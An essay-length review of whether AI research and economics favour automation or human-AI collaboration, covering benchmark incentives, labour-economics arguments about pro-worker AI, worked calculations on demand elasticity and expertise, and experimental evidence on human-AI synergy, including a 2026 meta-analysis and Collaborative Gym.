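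But neither review counted comparable papers on autonomous systems. If researchers published 2,000 of those over the same period, 420 is a sizable minority, and if they published 100,000, it is a negligible share. The growth figures also need a comparison, because research on autonomous agents was growing too. A proper count would take a random sample from the main conferences, have two people classify each paper separately, and report how often they agreed. It would also need a rule for the many papers that serve both purposes, such as those on making models faster. The choice of conferences could decide the result, since a sample that included the main HCI conference would look far more collaborative than one from machine learning conferences alone.

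*AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025) found little evidence that the principles of human-centred AI had reached patents or practical use. The paper attributes this partly to HCI's incentives and argues that the field should reward research that reaches the real world. If this is right, more papers on collaboration would not change much by themselves, because the existing ones already fail to reach products.

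The lean toward automation is easiest to see in benchmarks, but nobody has calculated what share of benchmarks show it. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) criticizes coding benchmarks for reducing everything to one end-to-end score, usually against a single reference solution. But it proposes more detailed feedback on the parts of an agent, which would help the builders of autonomous systems at least as much as anyone else. Some evaluations do include people. The bibliography of *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (2026) lists a proposal by Andreas Haupt and Brynjolfsson for "centaur evaluations", which score a person and an AI together, and a coding benchmark called CentaurEval. Collaborative Gym is also a test environment for people and agents.

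### Is autonomy just easier to measure?

Most of this could be due to how easy it is to score output, a more mundane explanation than culture. That ease also helps to explain why agents are black boxes. The Dartmouth proposal already described a well-defined problem as one where a machine can test whether an answer is valid.

Wang and colleagues' own formula for verifiability, meaning how well a person can tell whether an agent's work is right, shows how much more it costs to score collaboration:

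V = E[A(s, y)]

Here s is the person's verdict on a piece of work, y is the true verdict, A measures their agreement, and E is the average over many pieces of work. Suppose an agent repairs 70 of 100 faults, and a programmer correctly approves those 70 but also approves 20 of the 30 failures. She is right 80 times, so V is 0.8. A second agent also repairs 70, but its failures are easy to spot and she rejects all 30, so V is 1. Both agents score 70% on an ordinary benchmark. To tell them apart, someone, preferably several people, must read all 200 attempted repairs, and do so again for each new model. They also need the true verdicts, so the collaborative measure requires all the work of the autonomous one as well.

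Wang and colleagues more or less accept this explanation. They write that researchers must choose between expensive human studies that do not scale and autonomous benchmarks that leave people out, and that machine learning has "largely chosen the latter". Simulated users would be cheaper, but current ones are too similar to one another and too cooperative, whereas real users leave things unsaid and change their minds halfway through.

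If the obstacle is measurement, researchers should take up collaboration wherever it becomes easy to measure; if it is culture, they should go on ignoring it even then. The few cases that Wang and colleagues describe support the measurement explanation. Once developers had reward models, which are programs trained to predict human preferences, they used them to turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT. The coding company Cursor has more than 400 million decisions a day in which programmers accept or reject a suggestion. It used them to improve its autocomplete tool and learned that the timing of a suggestion matters as much as its content. Academic researchers have nothing like Cursor's data, so measurement is probably a bigger obstacle in universities than in companies with a popular product.

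Culture is still part of the explanation. HCI researchers face the same costs but run the studies anyway because their reviewers expect them to, while machine learning reviewers accept a benchmark score. A habit that began as a way to save money can become a standard for good work, and cheaper studies would not immediately change that standard. But the measurement explanation suggests starting with shared interaction data and more realistic simulated users, neither of which requires changing a discipline's beliefs first.

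Such data could also be used to train autonomous models. Wang and colleagues write that "we don't know" whether their proposals lead to better collaboration or merely collect human signals for that training.

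## Economic theory on whether AI can favour workers

Better benchmarks and more interaction data might produce AI systems that work well with people, but economists disagree about whether those people would then earn more, or even keep their jobs. Unger and Narayanan cite work by Brynjolfsson and by Acemoglu and colleagues on the economics.

### The Turing trap, premise by premise

Brynjolfsson acknowledges that automation, like augmentation, raises labour productivity (the value of output per hour worked), and that higher productivity raises average incomes. But no economic law guarantees that everyone will share the gain.

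His second premise is that workers have the bargaining power to insist on a share only while production needs them. Economists call a machine that copies a worker a substitute, and one that lets her do something new a complement. Employers pay more for a labourer who drives a bulldozer than for one who digs with a shovel. Brynjolfsson thinks augmentation has been far more important than automation for most of the past two centuries, and cites median wages, which have grown more than tenfold since 1820. The figure is weaker evidence than he suggests, because plenty of automation happened over the same period and a long-run average cannot separate its effects from those of augmentation.

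The third premise concerns who owns knowledge. For most of history, useful knowledge stayed in people's heads, where nobody else could own it. Brynjolfsson relies on the theory of incomplete contracts, which holds that no contract covers every eventuality, so whoever controls an asset that production needs has more bargaining power when the parties renegotiate. A skilled worker's knowledge is such an asset, but once a firm has turned it into software, the firm can own, copy and sell it. This is a problem for the agenda, because white-box agents also need records of how people work. By Brynjolfsson's reasoning, a lawyer who explains her deletions to a recording system gives away some of her bargaining power, whichever kind of agent the company trains on the record.

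Brynjolfsson argues that a fully automated economy could tax the owners of the machines and share the proceeds, but that people no longer needed for production would be badly placed to defend the arrangement. They would lack the power to improve their position, a situation he calls the Turing trap. He cites the precedent of free trade, where economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners went back on the deal as they gained power. I find this the most speculative of his premises, because pensioners do no paid work and in many democracies they have defended their incomes fairly well by voting.

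The last premise is that people have excess incentives to automate. A standard theorem says that under certain conditions a market reaches a point where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Brynjolfsson points out that the theorem fails when there are innovations, or externalities, which are effects on people outside the deal, such as the harm that layoffs do to a town. He then describes why three groups find automation tempting:

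- Researchers like to copy human abilities because people who have an ability prove that it is possible, which makes it a safe project for a graduate student.
- Managers see labour as the largest item in the budget, and they can easily test a machine that takes over one known task.
- Legislators have taxed labour more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

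These incentives explain why people automate. Brynjolfsson's argument that they automate too much also depends on the claim that augmentation would have created more value. He compares Amazon with an imaginary bookshop chain that only replaced its cashiers with robots. Amazon created far more value for customers, but it is an odd example of technology that benefits workers. Acemoglu and his co-authors report that it created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, where pay is low because the skills needed are common.

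Of Brynjolfsson's examples, the airline pilot is the most favourable to workers. Jet engines made pilots far more productive, yet the number of pilots still grew because demand for air travel rose even faster than their productivity. That outcome depended at least as much on demand as on the technology. In an endnote he concedes that the distinction between complements and substitutes, though clear in theory, "can be trickier in practice".

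### Five classes of technology

Unger and Narayanan link to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) version of *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (working paper 34854). Its abstract is slightly more cautious than the one in the version the Hamilton Project published at Brookings in February 2026. Acemoglu and colleagues write in the NBER abstract that market failures "may lead to" underinvestment in pro-worker AI, and in the Brookings abstract that they do lead to it.

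Acemoglu and colleagues define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five classes, all of which raise productivity, and illustrate most of them with an electrician's work.

| Class | Example | Value of expertise | Labour's share of income | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Up or down | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
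| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric stripper | Up or down | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Blood oximeter | Up for newcomers, perhaps down for existing experts | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| New-task-creating | Ethernet, fibre optics | Up | Up | Yes |

The cable stripper's effect on electricians' earnings is ambiguous because it depends on prices. Electricians finish each job sooner, but their earnings drop if the price of an installation falls faster than the number of installations rises. The oximeter lets a medical technician take a reading that used to require a blood draw, a laboratory and a doctor or nurse, which is good for the technician but less good for the people who used to do that work. Ethernet created a need for new expertise because someone had to plan, install and maintain the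 networks.

Much of what people call augmentation therefore belongs in the first class, in which Acemoglu and his co-authors see no guaranteed benefit to workers. A lawyer who reviews contracts faster with a white-box agent is in the same position as the electrician with the new wire stripper. The agent would be clearly pro-worker only if it created tasks for lawyers that no lawyer does now.

There is good historical evidence that new tasks can keep up labour's share of income. Machines took over much work in the twentieth century, yet labour's share of US income rose during its first eight decades. The paper cites an estimate that more than six in ten workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940. Labour's share of value added in US manufacturing then fell from 74% to 46% between 1981 and 2016. Even when new tasks keep labour's share up, they may not help the people who lost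 the old ones. New work kept appearing after 1980, but much of it was in professional, technical and managerial jobs, which were mostly out of reach for the factory and office workers whom automation had displaced.

The three economists also imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first directs "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, so airlines no longer have to pay for training and experience. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, but it also helps novices compete with veterans. The third teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. The economists call only this one unequivocally pro-worker, because hardly any spacecraft mechanics exist yet and so nobody loses. They admit that this case is unusual, and that today's trainees will face the same competition once a better version arrives. The same kind of software can thus be new-task-creating at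 first and expertise-levelling later.

The economist Gans argues in *wtf is pro worker ai* that the definition contradicts itself, because expertise commands a high price when it is scarce, and a tool that expands workers' capabilities makes it less scarce. He compares the oximeter class with teaching, his own job. People who could read once earned a premium, and schools ended it by teaching everybody to read, but nobody thinks schools are bad for workers. Acemoglu and his co-authors can reply, as they already state explicitly, that a technology outside their pro-worker class may still be good for society. That reply keeps the definition consistent but makes it less useful, since a developer who knows that a tool is "ambiguous" still doesn't know whether to build it.

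### Why markets might undersupply pro-worker AI

Firms that want profits should want tools that make workers more productive, so if they are not buying them, there must be a reason. Acemoglu and his co-authors first consider that the tools may not work, may be less profitable than the alternatives, or may look pointless to firms that expect AGI within a few years. They doubt that these reasons are a full explanation. But they also write that "no authoritative estimates exist" of where AI investment is going and call their own assessment informal, so it is uncertain whether the shortage they want to explain exists.

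The paper's best mechanism concerns rents, meaning pay above what a worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a specialist produces $100 of value an hour and earns $50, but could earn only $30 in another job. A machine could produce $90 an hour at a cost of $35. The firm makes $50 an hour from the specialist and $55 from the machine, so it buys the machine. The firm gains $5 an hour, but output falls by $10 and the specialist loses $20. Managers in conflict with a union have a similar motive, because automation reduces their dependence on its members. The paper cites evidence that firms aim automation at tasks with high rents. If so, a firm could reject a tool that would make the specialist more productive and choose a worse one, because the better tool would also make her harder to replace.

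The argument about developers is looser. It rests mostly on causes that Acemoglu listed again in his July essay, such as the large companies' existing business and the fixation on AGI. Workers may also resist tools they have to learn. Acemoglu and his co-authors accept that the market might eventually correct some of this if pro-worker tools offered untapped profits. Gans asks what exactly the market fails to price, as it fails to price pollution from fossil fuels, and finds their answer too brief to support their list of policies.

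*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a more definite answer. In its model, a firm that lays off workers does not pay for the sales that other firms lose as a result. Take ten equal firms, again with invented numbers. Each can save $100 by automating, but its former workers then spend less, which costs the ten firms $150 in total. A firm that automates saves $100 and bears only $15 of that loss, so it automates. If all ten do so, each saves $100 and loses $150. Managers can foresee this, but each firm still does better by automating. More competition can make the outcome worse, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the loss it causes.

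The model requires AI to displace workers faster than the rest of the economy can absorb them. Narayanan, who forecasts gradual change over decades, might not share that assumption. The argument is also about lost wages, so a tool that made workers twice as productive and left half of them redundant would presumably do the same damage, although most people would call it augmentation.

### Tadepalli's objection

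Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, generalises that last point. He accepts the usual definitions of automation and augmentation, but thinks they predict the effect on workers only if nothing else in the economy changes. When a technology makes something cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that producers need more labour in total, even though each unit takes less. This is the Jevons paradox, and the reverse also happens. Fertiliser does none of a farm worker's tasks and raises what each farm produces, but people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers.

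Tadepalli takes his other main example from an essay by David Oks. Cash machines took over part of a bank teller's job, but they increased demand for branches and so helped tellers' employment. The iPhone was not meant to replace tellers, but it made mobile banking possible, and banks then needed fewer branches and tellers. The fertiliser example is clearer, because one could call mobile banking automation even if Apple never had tellers in mind. A customer who pays in a cheque by phone is using software for something a teller used to do.

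Tadepalli also challenges one of the paper's own cases, a search tool called More Like This that helps US patent examiners find earlier inventions. He says Acemoglu and his co-authors concede that its status depends on whether the patent office uses the saved time to employ fewer examiners. Their actual condition is whether examiners can now make comparisons that were previously infeasible, or only do their existing tasks faster. But that also depends on how the office uses the tool, so Tadepalli's objection still holds.

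Acemoglu and colleagues concede that pro-worker AI "is not a fundamentally distinct technology" and describe it as a vision for how to use existing and emerging technologies. They compare an AI assistant for cleaners in the Pacific Northwest, which gives workers advice and checks their results, with the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two are technologically much alike and attribute the difference to "intention rather than technology".

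This fits poorly with how Unger and Narayanan use the paper. They argue that collaboration poses different technical problems from automation, while the economists they cite for their alternative attribute much of the difference to how employers use a tool. The two views are partly compatible, because the economists also say that designing systems that collaborate well is difficult and an important area for research. But an employer could still use a well-designed collaborative agent to reduce staff.

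### A worked example

A calculation shows how far Tadepalli's objection goes. If a product takes 10 hours of work at $50 an hour and competition keeps its price at cost, it sells for $500.

- **Case A, automation:** AI does 5 of the 10 hours at almost no cost, and people do the other 5.
- **Case B, augmentation:** people still do every task, but AI makes each hour twice as productive, so the work takes 5 hours.

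In both cases the product now takes 5 hours of human work and costs $250. The number of hours that workers get in total depends on how much more of the product people buy at half the price. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If e is the same at every price, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^e. Each unit needs half as much labour, so

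total hours after ÷ total hours before = 0.5 × 2^e

The ratio is above 1 only if e is above 1. Here is what happens in each case to a firm that used to sell 100 units and so paid for 1,000 hours:

| Elasticity e | Units sold | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 141 | 707 |
| 1 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 1,414 |
| 2 | 400 | 2,000 |

The results in the table don't depend on whether the firm automated or augmented. If demand resembles the demand for food, about 30% or more of the hours disappear, and if it resembles the demand for air travel after the jet engine, the workforce grows. On these assumptions Tadepalli is right, and a worker who knows that a tool "augments" can't tell from that whether her job is safe.

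The example omits some things that don't change that conclusion. If the product also contains $500 of materials, the saving lowers the price only from $1,000 to $750, and total hours rise only if e exceeds about 2.4. The same is true without the materials if a firm with little competition keeps half the saving as profit. Both changes make layoffs more likely, and equally so in the two cases. The example also leaves out what buyers do with the money they save. At an elasticity of 0.5, their spending on the product falls from $50,000 to about $35,000, and spending the difference on other things supports jobs elsewhere.

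The example also omits new tasks, which is more serious. In both cases the product stays the same and only gets cheaper. When buildings acquired data networks, customers were buying something new, and electricians had work that nobody had done before. Such a technology increases the amount people want to buy at any given price, so the elasticity of demand for the old product is of little use in predicting its effect. But neither case A nor case B includes such a technology, and augmentation that only speeds up existing work should not be credited with creating new tasks.

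### Which five hours the AI takes

The example also holds the wage at $50, but the two cases begin to differ once the wage can change. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that the effect of automation on a job depends on which tasks it removes as well as how many. If software automates the simple tasks, the remaining work is harder, fewer people qualify for it, and their pay rises. If it automates the difficult tasks, more people qualify and pay falls.

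Their main illustration compares two kinds of American clerk who both did a lot of routine work 40 years ago. Software took over filing and basic arithmetic from accounting clerks, leaving them with the difficult reconciliations. Their wages rose 39% and their employment fell 32%. Scanners and software took over tracking and pricing calculations from inventory clerks, who still did the counting and stocking. Their wages fell 13% and their employment rose 175%.

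Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise a task required by how specialised the vocabulary in its description was. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18% and employment tended to fall. Separately, occupations that lost tasks tended to lose both pay and jobs. The vocabulary measure is indirect, and because the data end in 2018, they mostly describe software that followed explicit rules. An AI that learns from examples can take over expert tasks that earlier programs could not, which would make the inventory clerk's experience more common.

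Case A now has two versions. If the AI takes the five simple hours and the wage for the remaining work rises to $60, the product costs $300. If it takes the five expert hours and the wage falls to $35, the product costs $175. The wages are invented, but with an elasticity of exactly 1 they give this result.

| What happens | Wage | Change in total hours |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes the simple hours | $60 | 17% fewer |
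| AI takes the expert hours | $35 | 43% more |
| AI makes every hour twice as productive | $50 | No change |

The total wage bill is the same in all three rows, but it goes to different people. Veterans would choose the first row, and people trying to enter the trade would choose the second. The third row, augmentation, is the least disruptive because it changes neither the mix of tasks nor who can do them, but it is also the only row in which nobody's hourly pay rises. So the distinction between automation and augmentation matters once expertise is taken into account, but it doesn't simply divide technologies into good and bad ones for workers.

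When barriers to an occupation fall, employment in it can also rise while pay falls. Acemoglu and his co-authors give the example of taxi driving, which stopped requiring knowledge of the streets once drivers had apps. According to their endnotes, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while drivers' average income fell from 67% to 55% of the national average. (The main text gives the rise in numbers as about 60%, but these figures imply 170%.) They don't count ride-hailing as pro-worker, though they acknowledge that millions of people chose the work over their other options.

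Under this framework, white-box agents could either help or hurt expert workers. In the invented contract review, the lawyer corrected the agent because she knew about the new policy and the further orders. An agent that depends on such knowledge makes it more valuable. But a designer could also make the agent's sources and reasoning so clear that a paralegal could supervise it, which many clients would welcome. That transparency would level expertise and might lower lawyers' pay.

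### Who gets the savings

The calculation assumes that the AI costs almost nothing, so workers receive the whole price of the product in both cases. Suppose the supplier charges $20 for each of the five hours its AI works. The product in case A then costs $350, of which workers get 71% and the supplier 29%. The supplier of the productivity tool in case B could also charge $100 a unit, which would give the same split. How much workers and the supplier can each charge depends on how easily the other can do without them.

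The worker in case A may be as indispensable as the worker in case B, whose tool is useless without her, so Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining does not necessarily favour case B. In case A, the firm cannot sell anything without the worker if the tasks in her five remaining hours take years to learn, but it can replace her within the week if anybody could do them. Her bargaining power therefore depends again on expertise, and on whether the AI can learn those tasks by watching her do them.

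It also depends on factors unrelated to AI design, such as unions, labour law and the number of other employers nearby. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes most workers' sluggish wage growth to policy decisions that favoured employers, and very little of it to technology. Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion but emphasises demand and redistribution rather than power at work. Both positions leave little for engineers to do. Brynjolfsson and the pro-worker paper would counter that technology itself affects who has power, as when a firm automates a task to get rid of the workers who were earning rents from it.

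### When automation half works

Both cases also assume that the AI does its share of the work correctly. The engineering argument is strongest when the AI makes mistakes. In The Atlantic, Autor and Manyika compare imperfect automation to jumping halfway across a canyon. If a tool is designed to do a task alone, the person has little to do while it works and gets little help from it when it fails.

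Their main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed after leaving Rio de Janeiro for Paris in June 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disengaged as designed, handing control to the crew. The plane could still fly normally, but the pilots had little recent practice at flying by hand, and they faced inconsistent information and at least nineteen warning and caution messages. They put the aircraft into a stall and never recovered. Autor and Manyika follow the historian David Mindell in identifying two failures. The autopilot gave the crew no useful support when they needed it, and its earlier reliability had let their skills decay.

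Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the heads-up display, a transparent screen that shows the aircraft's direction, pitch, power and speed in the pilot's line of sight. The pilot still flies the plane, so their hands are already on the controls if the display fails during a landing. They report that airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots landed with the display than when the plane landed itself. This comparison is better evidence than the crash, because a single accident cannot show how autopilots have affected safety overall.

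The same problem reduces the time saved in case A. Suppose the AI does its five hours of work incorrectly on one product in five. If it flags its errors, a worker redoes those five hours when necessary. This adds an average of one hour per product, for a total of 6 hours. If it doesn't flag them, she has to check every product. At two hours per check, the total rises to 8 hours, and most of the saving is lost. She may also become worse at finding errors because she no longer does the work herself. In case B she does the work with the tool's help, so she is more likely to notice a mistake as it happens, although a tool can mislead an active user too.

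This is a reason to design for collaboration regardless of the elasticity of demand or the effect on wages, because the product is better or costs less to get right. It applies only while people have to act as the fail-safe. Autor and Manyika see no point in collaborating with a car's automatic transmission, which simply works. In August 2025 they expected that AI would remain unready for full automation for most of the following decade. If its reliability improves faster than that, more jobs will stop needing a human fail-safe, and this reason will no longer apply to them.

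## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

Experimenters can measure whether a person who works with an AI catches its mistakes or adds new ones. They give the same task to people alone, to the AI alone and to people who can use the AI, then compare the three average scores. Suppose people alone score 70 out of 100, the AI alone scores 85, and people with the AI score 80. The gain over people alone is 80 − 70 = 10. The synergy is the score of people with the AI minus the higher of the other two scores, or 80 − 85 = −5.

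A company that sells the AI as an assistant will advertise the ten-point gain. A manager who wants to automate the task can reply that keeping the person lowers the score by five points and adds a salary. To answer the manager, Unger and Narayanan need to show either positive synergy in some important kinds of work or a reason to keep people involved that does not depend on the score.

A synergy of −5 can also occur when people do better alone than the AI does. If people alone scored 85, the AI alone 70 and the two together 80, the AI would have misled people into doing worse than they would have without it. That result would not be a reason to give the AI the whole task.

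### The meta-analysis of October 2026

Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School and Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT have pooled hundreds of these experiments in *AutoAnalysis*. They registered their search strategy, eligibility rules and main analyses in advance. The figures below come from the run of 26 October 2026.

The search started in June with 1,759 records from two databases and from twelve earlier reviews on subjects such as education, programming and clinical medicine. Agents collected the references of each qualifying paper and the works that cited it, then did the same for each new paper that qualified. This produced 15,495 records, from which the agents selected 420 papers. Papers had to be in English and report more than how much people liked the AI.

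The agents extracted 1,955 effect sizes from the 420 papers, one for each combination of experiment, treatment and outcome. Each effect size is a Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation in the example above is 10 points, the gain of 10 is a g of 1.0 and the synergy of −5 is a g of −0.5.

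| People with AI, compared with | Effect sizes | Experiments | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1,955 | 451 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| The better of the two alone | 171 | 54 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, adding AI raises people's scores by about 5 points on average, but the pair scores an average of 3.5 points below whichever of the two does better alone. These averages come from different sets of experiments, so their sum is not the AI's lead over people. About 400 of the 451 experiments never tested the AI alone, so they can't help a manager decide whether to keep a person on the task.

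When the researchers dropped the experiments with the most unusual results, the synergy shrank to −0.20 and the gain to 0.45, and both remained statistically significant. The synergy measure is biased slightly downward because it compares the person and AI together with whichever of them scored higher alone, and the higher of two noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. But the bias is only about 0.08 if the person and the AI are equally good and each average comes from 50 independent results. The gain may be overstated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. However, a standard method for estimating missing studies added none.

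The averages don't reliably predict the result for any particular job, because more than 90% of the variation in both sets of results reflects real differences between experiments. The agents may also have misread some papers. Vaccaro and her colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. A separate agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions. It found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers whose figures it checked.

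Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found the same pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 370 effect sizes, mostly from experiments with AI that predates generative AI. The gain was 0.64 and the synergy was −0.23. That synergy figure lies inside the interval around the newer one, −0.35, so the difference is not evidence that pairs are getting worse. The two analyses share almost no studies, but the same three people designed both, so their agreement is only partly independent confirmation.

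### What went with better results

AI improved people's performance most where the AI alone was better than the person alone (p = 0.007). This is almost automatic, since a person who copies a stronger AI will match its performance. The AI outperformed people mainly in decision tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis, while the two performed more alike in creation tasks, such as writing.

Division of labour is the more useful finding. When people and AI handled different parts of a task, both the gain (p = 0.005) and the synergy (p = 0.031) were better. An invented example shows how this could work. Take 200 cases, half of them routine and half unusual:

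| Who does the work | Routine cases right | Unusual cases right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 70 |
| AI alone | 100 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 85 |
| AI does routine, person does unusual | 100 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 90 |

The synergy is now +5, and the person and the AI achieved it without having to discuss any cases. But somebody has to know in advance which cases the AI will get wrong. If the AI instead got 85 of every 100 right in both groups, its score working alone would be the same, but it would beat the person in both groups, and dividing the work would only lower the combined score.

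Narayanan pointed out in the keynote published by AI as Normal Technology that an agent with 70% accuracy may succeed every time on the same 70% of tasks, or it may fail unpredictably on any of them. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguishes between these cases. The team measured consistency and other aspects of reliability in models released over about two years, and found that accuracy had risen dramatically but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that automation is harder than benchmarks suggest. Unpredictable failures also make it harder to decide which work to give to the person.

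People also gained more when the AI provided explanations (p = 0.002). This is mildly encouraging for white-box agents, though experiments that add or remove visible steps on the same task are a better test. Crowdworkers, hired online for short tasks, gained less than other participants.

Vaccaro and her colleagues treat all of these patterns as hypotheses. They tested each factor separately and did not correct for the number of tests. If twenty factors had no effect, one would on average still have a p-value below 0.05. Tasks that divide easily may also have other features that help the pair.

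### Two readings of negative synergy

One could respond to the negative average by leaving the task to the AI or by designing the collaboration better. The 200 invented cases show the assumptions each response would require.

Suppose the person and the AI both answer every case, and the person decides what to do when they disagree. If their mistakes on the unusual cases are independent, they are both right on 116 cases and both wrong on 6. The AI alone is right on 54, and the person alone on 24. If the person can't tell who is right and follows the AI in a fraction f of the 78 disagreements, the pair's score is

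70 + f × (85 − 70)

With f at two-thirds, the pair scores 80, which matches the result at the start of this section. Any f between 0 and 1 gives a positive gain and a negative synergy, the pattern in both meta-analyses. People can produce this pattern by taking a better adviser's advice some of the time, even if they can't tell when to take it.

On the first reading, the obvious improvement is to set f to 1, which raises the pair's score to 85 and frees the person for other work. On the second, the 24 cases that only the person gets right are worth pursuing. A person who always knew whom to believe would score 97. To beat the AI, she would have to settle more than 54 of the 78 disagreements correctly, or about 70%. An agent that showed its sources and its uncertainty might help her do that.

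The choice depends on how often the person is right when the AI is wrong, which can't be worked out from average scores. If this never happens, no design can produce synergy on that task. It also happens less often as the AI improves. If it happens in only 4 of 200 cases, perfect collaboration raises accuracy by two percentage points over the AI alone, and the person's time may cost more than that gain is worth.

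Delegation is also difficult, because a firm has to know that the AI is better before it withdraws the person, and has to keep checking afterwards. The experiments measure performance on the task at hand, and Vaccaro and her colleagues acknowledge that their estimates cannot show effects on learning or on whether people keep their skills. A hospital might reasonably accept worse performance today to have competent doctors in ten years. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the doctor involved despite negative synergy, but it isn't evidence that the pair works better.

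The second reading is hard to refute if its supporters can blame every failure on poor design. A fair test would specify the collaborative design in advance and compare it with the AI alone on the same tasks.

### Collaborative Gym

Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) ran something close to that test in *Collaborative Gym*. They chose three tasks in which the person contributes something the agent lacks. When planning a trip, travellers have preferences they have not stated. When writing the "related work" section of a research paper, the researcher knows the field. When analysing tables of data, the person knows the data and the agent is good at code.

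The person and the agent share a text editor and, for data analysis, a code notebook. Either can edit these or send a message at any time, without having to take turns as people do with a chatbot. The agent can also decide to wait. The software notifies the agent when the person writes or edits something, and when nothing has happened for a while.

Ninety-nine people completed 150 sessions, 50 for each task, with an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They then compared the joint results with what a fully autonomous agent had made from the original requests.

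| Task | Joint result preferred | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86% | 76% to 96% |
| Data analysis | 74% | 62% to 86% |
| Related work | 66% | 53% to 79% |

The judges had helped to make one of the two results, which may have led them to rate it generously. The autonomous agent worked only from the first request, so part of the difference comes from telling an agent more about what you want, and a longer first request might have achieved some of that. Because the experiment had no group of people working alone, it cannot establish synergy. It does show pairs beating the AI, which is the comparison most of the studies in *AutoAnalysis* lack.

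A larger set of trials, in which GPT-4o also played the person, is less flattering. The simulated person had hidden information, such as a budget, and the pair had 30 steps to finish. Shao and colleagues scored quality only for finished work, where collaboration generally did better. But pairs often ran out of steps, and the comparison changes if unfinished work scores zero:

| Task (GPT-4o agent) | Finished: alone / pair | Score when finished: alone / pair | Score with unfinished work as zero: alone / pair |
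|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 87% / 74% | 0.59 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.49 |
| Related work | 96% / 97% | 0.58 / 0.66 | 0.56 / 0.64 |
| Data analysis | 99% / 89% | 0.41 / 0.43 | 0.40 / 0.39 |

On this stricter count, the pair clearly wins only at related work. The real participants made sure the job got done and so finished every session, which means the step limit probably exaggerates the problem. But it does show that collaboration takes extra time, which quality scores don't measure.

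Bad communication caused much of that loss. Three of the researchers read all 150 real sessions and found communication failures in 65% of them. Agents did not tell the person what they were doing or that they had finished, or they summarised their work poorly. In 40% of sessions the agent lost track of the situation, for instance by repeating a question the person had already answered. One agent kept running into the same coding problem without taking the person's suggestion or asking for help. Satisfaction was lowest for related work, at 3.06 out of 5. In those sessions, people with firm views on how to organise the papers often had to give step-by-step instructions.

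These failures come from 2024 models, and newer ones may make fewer of them. The comparisons between designs should stay relevant for longer because they kept the model fixed. In one comparison, 20 professional travel planners and 20 data analysts used the same agent with and without having to take turns. In each group, 14 of the 20 preferred to work without turns. Either result alone could easily be due to chance, but if people had no preference, 28 or more out of 40 would choose the version without turns less than 1% of the time. Scores for the quality of the work rose only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.84 for travel and from 0.79 to 0.81 for data.

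In another comparison, Shao and colleagues added a step that an agent working alone would not need. Before choosing each specific action, the agent had to decide whether to act, send a message or wait. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the simulated travel task, this raised the share of finished plans from 68% to 94%.

The simulated trials also give some evidence against the rival view that a better autonomous agent is automatically a better partner. On the related-work task, the open model Llama 3.1 had the highest score of the four models working alone, 0.73, but fell to 0.68 with a simulated person, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Four models and a simulated user are weak evidence, but researchers who tested the models only on their own would have picked the wrong partner here.

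### Do people still add value as AI improves?

On 16 October 2026, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm behind a major mathematical result without human input, using 14 million tokens of output. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The resulting paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026), refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes as the claim that the hardest cases of 3-SAT take exponential time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true or false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The new algorithm's running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

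In his July keynote, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" in which people connect distant fields, though he allowed for exceptions in narrow domains. Three months later, Anthropic published a paper on a problem in logic. The paper cites three works on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. These citations don't prove that the connection between the two subjects was creative, but they make "nowhere close" hard to defend.

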